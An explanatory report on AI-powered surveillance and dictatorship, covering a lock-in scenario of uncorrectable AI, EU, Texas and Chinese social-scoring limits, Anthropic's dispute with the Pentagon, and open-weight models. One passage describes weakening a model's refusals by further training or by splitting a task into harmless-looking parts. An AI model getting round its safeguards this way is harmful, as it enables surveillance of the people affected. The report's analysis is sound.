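A March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance, according to Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*. Nigeria spent over $470 million, almost a quarter of the total. Chinese companies and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment, and Israeli firms supplied many of the other systems.

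Spending figures show what governments bought, but not how much of the technology works or whether officers act on what it finds. Even a system that works may achieve little, as the trial at London railway stations showed.

The evidence of use is weaker. According to Bencherif, the study found little sign that the cameras reduced crime, and found clusters of them in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise or protests have taken place. This suggests a political purpose, though protests and cameras are also common in city centres for ordinary reasons.

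The evidence of an effect on protest is weaker still. Bencherif argues that the cameras stop protests from forming because people know the state can identify them. He cites CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, which documented a decline in free expression and assembly in 14 countries. But arrests, restrictive laws and internet shutdowns could have caused the same decline. To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparison like the one between Chinese prefectures.

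Democracies use similar technology. Sania and colleagues found features that can enable authoritarian practices in systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel, as well as China and Russia.

### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

A government that prevents protest may still fall for other reasons. The table lists the main ways authoritarian regimes have ended, although several often occur together.

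| How the regime ends | Example | What surveillance can do |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Spain after Franco died in 1975 | Watch rival successors, but not keep the ruler alive |
| Elite split or coup | Portugal's army officers in 1974 | Detect plots, unless the plotters control the surveillance |
| Revolt | Tunisia in 2011 | Identify organisers and deter others from joining |
| Military defeat | Nazi Germany in 1945 | Catch spies, but do little against a stronger army |
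| Economic failure | The Soviet Union in 1991 | Suppress protests about shortages, but not end the shortages |

Surveillance addresses revolt most directly, and the Chinese studies support this. But technology has not always favoured the government. According to Diendan's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, social media helped protesters remove four long-serving dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen in the early 2010s. Governments have since learned to use the same networks to find organisers.

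Surveillance might also reduce the risk of a coup. Xu suggests, but did not test, that a ruler who can stop protests early needs the army less, and the army then has less power to overthrow him.

Surveillance could help or harm the economy. The Stasi study found lasting economic damage, while Chinese security contracts helped AI companies develop more products. Those companies' success doesn't show that the whole economy gains, because the government could have spent the money on something more useful.

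Surveillance in East Germany appeared to work for decades. According to *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021), the uprising of 1953 was the country's only major political unrest until 1989, and the regime would arguably have fallen in 1953 without Soviet military help. In 1989 the Soviet Union did not send troops, and the regime fell despite having one of the densest informant networks in history.

Stopping revolts would not be enough to make a regime permanent. Suppose each of the five causes has a 1 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year. The total risk is then about 5 per cent a year, and the regime has an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If surveillance eliminated revolt and changed nothing else, that chance would rise only to 13 per cent. Even if AI cut the total risk to 0.1 per cent a year, the regime would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. These percentages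 are invented, and real risks affect one another, but a permanent regime would have to bring every risk close to zero.

In his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan considered how that might happen. He argued that the most extreme dictatorships tended to soften when a leader died and the successors no longer wanted to continue his policies, as happened after Stalin and Mao. These successors also saw from freer countries that another system worked better. Caplan therefore worried about technologies that could extend a leader's life or make successors more loyal, and about a world government that would leave no freer country for comparison.

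There is some evidence from East Germany that people are more likely to protest if they have experienced an alternative to the regime. *A Glimpse of Freedom* found that places Allied forces had occupied before handing them to the Soviets were 15 percentage points more likely to protest in 1953. A global dictatorship would prevent contact with any alternative and would have no foreign enemy to defeat it.

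Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for rules or values so established that later generations cannot change them. AI could contribute to lock-in by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. An AI system could also keep applying a ruler's instructions after the ruler died, and engineers could copy it to new machines as old ones wore out.

This would address succession and elite splits, which ordinary surveillance leaves largely unsolved. But the system would need to interpret its instructions in situations the dead ruler had never imagined. If nobody could change it, a serious mistake would go uncorrected and might ruin the economy or lose a war. Giving a few people the power to change it would also let them replace the ruler's aims with their own.

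No existing state is close to running itself this way. The measured effects concern local unrest, arrests and opinions over a few years, so they cannot show that a dictatorship would last for centuries. The argument that a dictatorship could become permanent depends mainly on future AI replacing soldiers, officials and successors, and much less on face recognition or social credit.

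## Laws, company rules and institutions that limit such systems

Laws, AI companies and city councils can all restrict how governments watch and rate people. The European Union has gone furthest in law by banning AI-based social scoring. Because the ban applies only to AI systems, it might not stop a city from rating its residents with a spreadsheet.

### The EU ban, clause by clause

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It binds public authorities and private companies, and covers those who supply a scoring system as well as those who use it. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that a practice is illegal only if it meets three conditions:

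1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
3. The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to where the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

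Social behaviour is a much broader category, which in the guidelines includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The ban usually doesn't cover a one-off assessment from a single context. It also doesn't cover most ratings of companies, including grades like the ones China is introducing.

The third condition is met if the worse treatment is either in an unrelated context or disproportionate. An insurer that used AI to set someone's life insurance premiums from their bank spending would be penalising them in an unrelated context. A child protection agency that took children from their parents over missed doctor's appointments would be acting disproportionately. Unfavourable treatment does not require actual harm, so picking someone out for extra fraud checks counts. Rewards can also break the rule, since they leave other people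 worse off by comparison.

The ban still applies when a human signs the decision or a different organisation produced the AI score, as long as the score played a sufficiently important part in the decision. When a regulator investigates, the supplier and the user must show that the practice is legitimate. This matters because the people affected rarely know how a score works.

The maximum fine for practices prohibited under the EU's AI Act is 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as Evans and Nance note in *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*. Regulators have been able to impose penalties since 2 August 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A fine based on turnover has little effect on a government department, and the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. The Act also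 exempts AI systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has yet to be properly tested. The European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) points out, so a court could interpret the law differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written after the penalties took effect, reported that no regulator had announced any action over social scoring. Organisations may be obeying the ban, or regulators may not have looked very hard for violations.

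### Meritown, debtors and welfare claimants

The table applies the three conditions to systems like those described earlier, as if they operated in the EU. The answers are rough legal judgements.

| Condition | Meritown's scores | Court list of debtors | Welfare-fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an AI system | No, if software only adds up points | No, a court decides | Yes, if software learned from past cases |
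| Rates people over time | Yes | Arguably | Usually |
| Unrelated or disproportionate treatment | Probably both | Possibly | Depends on the data and the penalty |
| Likely result | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Illegal if it relies on irrelevant data |

One of the Commission's examples of illegal scoring is a municipality that uses AI to rate residents' trustworthiness. It marks them down for volunteering too little, returning library books late or leaving rubbish out on the wrong day. Those with low scores lose benefits or face more surveillance. Meritown also rates volunteering and rubbish disposal, and its police monitor people in the lowest class. If a machine-learning model calculated Meritown's scores, the ban would almost certainly apply.

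But because Meritown's formula is simple arithmetic, a European city that copied the rulebook might escape the AI Act, even though its residents would suffer the same penalties. The city would still have to obey the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the GDPR bars organisations from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The city would therefore struggle to justify using library records to decide whom the police should watch.

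A list of debtors would also fall outside the prohibition if a court decided each case without AI. A court that used a model to predict which debtors were hiding money would be more likely to breach it. The court could argue that a flight ban stops debtors from spending money they owe, but it would find it much harder to justify banning their children from private schools.

The welfare case depends mainly on which data the agency uses. The guidelines let it look for fraud using lawfully collected information that is relevant to the benefit. They say it may not use a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social media when these have no apparent connection to fraud. Another example in the guidelines resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's profiling and harsh demands for repayment drove families into debt.

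Some Dutch government systems broke laws that predate the AI Act. A court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud risks, was unlawful. The Dutch data protection authority also found that the tax administration had no legal basis for the personal data in its register of fraud signals. The AI Act therefore adds to existing protections, and in some cases the older laws may be easier to use.

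The ban offers much less protection against wrong conclusions drawn from relevant data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used income records, which are plainly relevant to benefits. A claimant facing the same scheme in Europe could argue that its demands were unjustified, but would first have to show that its simple averaging counted as AI.

### Texas's narrower ban

Texas has a similar ban in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The ban applies only to government bodies, so a private insurer or landlord can still score people. It uses the EU's two tests of unrelated and disproportionate treatment and adds a third for scoring that infringes a constitutional or other legal right.

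The Texas law also applies only if an agency intends to assign a social score or something similar, so an agency could argue that it only meant to estimate the risk of fraud. Residents with bad scores cannot sue under the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the agency 60 days to fix the problem.

### China's limits on social credit

China's central government has also restricted social credit, mainly to stop local officials from inventing their own penalties. Since 2019, for example, it has allowed cities to use personal scores only for rewards.

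The government also limits what agencies can record and which penalties they can add. Daum's *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations* discusses the drafts of two national directories, one for data and one for penalties. The government issued final versions in December 2021 and has since revised them. A local government that wants an extra penalty needs a local regulation to support it, which is harder to get than a change to an office's own rules.

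Rules in force since April 2026 limit how long companies' bad records stay public. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* describes three levels:

| Level | Examples | Earliest application for removal | Automatic removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Warnings, small fines | Depends on the record | Within 3 months |
| General | Large fines, confiscated profits | 3 months | Within 1 year |
| Serious | Very large fines, loss of a licence, blacklisting | 1 year | Within 3 years |

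Regulators can set different standards for their own industries. To get a record removed early, a company must correct the breach, meet all its obligations and publicly promise that its documents are genuine. It applies through the Credit China website, which must give the result within 10 working days, or 20 in a complex case. A company that lies gets a new public record that lasts three years, and cannot apply to remove the original one during that time.

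Once a credit repair succeeds, the credit platforms must stop using and sharing the old record. This should help with the outdated copies that joint punishment leaves behind, but only if every agency updates its own copy.

Caixin Global's *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (2025) describes a separate, one-time central bank policy for individuals' overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan each. The bank would remove the records of debts incurred between 2020 and 2025 if the borrower repaid them in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply, and there was no limit on the number of debts.

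### When the legislature reviews local penalties

Chinese citizens can ask the national legislature to review local rules that conflict with higher law. The legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission handles these requests and reports each year on a few selected cases. Changhao's *2025 Recording & Review Report* counts a record 6,705 requests in 2025.

In one case, Shanghai refused permanent household registration to applicants with a criminal record. The commission found this unnecessary and unreasonable, partly because no national law supported it and it conflicted with the constitutional principle of equality. Shanghai repealed the rule in November 2025. A year earlier, the commission had rejected local rules that denied some welfare benefits to people with criminal records or barred them from certain professions for life.

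The commission has also rejected penalties for relatives. In its December 2023 report, it examined a local notice that restricted the schooling, jobs and social insurance of close relatives of people involved in telecom fraud. It said that only the offender should bear legal responsibility, and the local body withdrew the notice. The same principle would rule out the Hengshui court's order to keep debtors' children out of private schools.

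These safeguards do very little to restrain the police, so someone the police have flagged in China has much weaker remedies than a company with an old fine. A flag in IJOP is not a credit record, so the rules on credit repair and permitted penalties don't apply to it. The commission's review depends largely on citizens knowing which rule has harmed them, but the instructions behind the detentions in Xinjiang were secret. At least some of those instructions also came from a Party command, which is outside the ordinary system for reviewing legislation.

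### What AI companies forbid

Companies that sell access to AI can set their own limits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* says the company restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, but allows police to use its models for suitable office work and analysis. An older Anthropic policy banned social scoring by name, along with covert tracking and predictive policing. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids customers from using agents to monitor people's online activity or movements without notice or consent.

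Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, reported that American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions.

Anthropic enforces its policy by training Claude to refuse some requests, watching for misuse and banning accounts. Each method has gaps. Claude refused to profile people for the Iranian units but helped build their software, and banning the consultant in Mali did not shut down the platform. A ban also comes only after the company has noticed the problem.

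### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most important test of company limits so far is in the United States. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

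Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

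In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei said that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values". The Pentagon said it did not want such surveillance either. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell calling the mass surveillance of Americans illegal.

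The two sides could agree on this and still disagree about the contract, because US law permits a lot of data analysis that many people would call mass surveillance. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, explain in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that federal statutes do not stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. An "all lawful uses" clause might therefore let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze the purchased phone locations of millions of Americans, while a ban on mass surveillance probably would not.

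In early March, Hegseth declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. His department ordered its staff to remove the products within 180 days. It had used two laws against the company, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing it for being a critic, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after applying the label, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her order still allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal.

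On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority pointed to occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also found that the Pentagon acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

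On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case. The exclusion that the Washington court upheld remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

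### Should a supplier have a veto?

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a company should not embed its products in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, such decisions belong to officials who answer to the public, not to an unelected company like Anthropic. The argument is strong when a supplier might interfere with a military operation already under way, because commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do.

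It is less convincing as an argument for making a company accept every lawful use before it signs. The government can buy from someone else, so one supplier's refusal is not really a veto. A refusal can still usefully draw attention to a power that legislators may never have debated. The civil liberties groups make this point about the data that agencies have bought for years with little public discussion.

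But the government's ability to switch suppliers also makes company limits fragile. They work only if every capable supplier keeps them, and a company that refuses risks losing business to one that doesn't. A statute against mass surveillance would bind the government whichever model it used.

### Models that anyone can run

A company cannot enforce its limits in the same way on an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download. The developer does not see users' requests and has no account to ban. A licence may forbid use for surveillance, but a secret police force has little reason to obey it.

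The model may still refuse some requests because of its training. A user who controls the weights can weaken these refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. A government can also avoid refusals by splitting the work into parts that look harmless.

Open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so company rules still keep governments from using the most capable systems for a while. That delay matters more for difficult engineering than for reading messages, which cheap open models can already do. Company rules are therefore more likely to hinder a small state that needs help building a surveillance platform than a state that already has the platform and the data.

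### When cities refuse the cameras

A government can't analyse records that nobody has collected, whichever AI model it uses. In the United States, towns and cities often decide whether to install number-plate cameras. Dozens have rejected proposals, switched off cameras or ended contracts over privacy and data sharing, according to a Newsweek report cited by the R Street Institute. About 122,000 of these cameras were still running nationwide.

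Flock Safety, a leading supplier of licence-plate readers, says that some cities removed its cameras because the public had lost trust, not because the technology had failed. An audit in Los Angeles suggests that accuracy can be a problem too. Over two months, police received 337 correct alerts about stolen cars and 161 alerts about cars that were not stolen, so about a third of the alerts were wrong. The cameras had matched the plates correctly in those 161 cases, so the fault probably lay in the records of stolen cars.

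Local refusal protects people who mostly drive within their own town much better than people who travel. Suppose cities remove a share s of all the cameras at random. A driver whose route used to pass *n* cameras still has a chance of

1 − sⁿ

of passing at least one. If half the cameras go, this chance is 50 per cent on a route that had one camera, but 97 per cent on a route that had five. One sighting reveals much less than five, so the removals still help, but they do not hide long journeys.

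Governments can also store records separately, so that a police officer cannot search tax, health and travel data together. The GDPR's limits on reusing data have a similar purpose. Separation protects people less than it used to, because AI can often match records that have no name or common number. For the same reason, deleting data protects people better than removing their names from it.

### How purchased data gets round local limits

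Federal agencies can often learn where people have been without using a city's cameras. The ACLU and CDT brief describes how data brokers collect locations from phone apps and sell them. The US military has bought such data from a company whose sources included a weather app, dating apps and a popular Muslim prayer app. Other defence agencies have bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

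The brief argues for one side, but much of its evidence comes from the agencies themselves. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database, but staff could search it with internal approval, without permission from a judge or outside body.

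National agencies can also combine data from many places. Immigration officials have built profiles of millions of US residents from utility records, driving licences and number plates held in state, local and commercial databases. Border officials use software to analyse drivers' travel patterns and flag vehicles for agents to stop. If a town stops using its cameras, agencies lose one source, but they can still track its residents through their phones and other towns' cameras.

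In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Intelligence agencies interpret that ruling narrowly, so they can still buy a similar history from a data broker without asking a judge. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring agencies to get a warrant before they buy such data.
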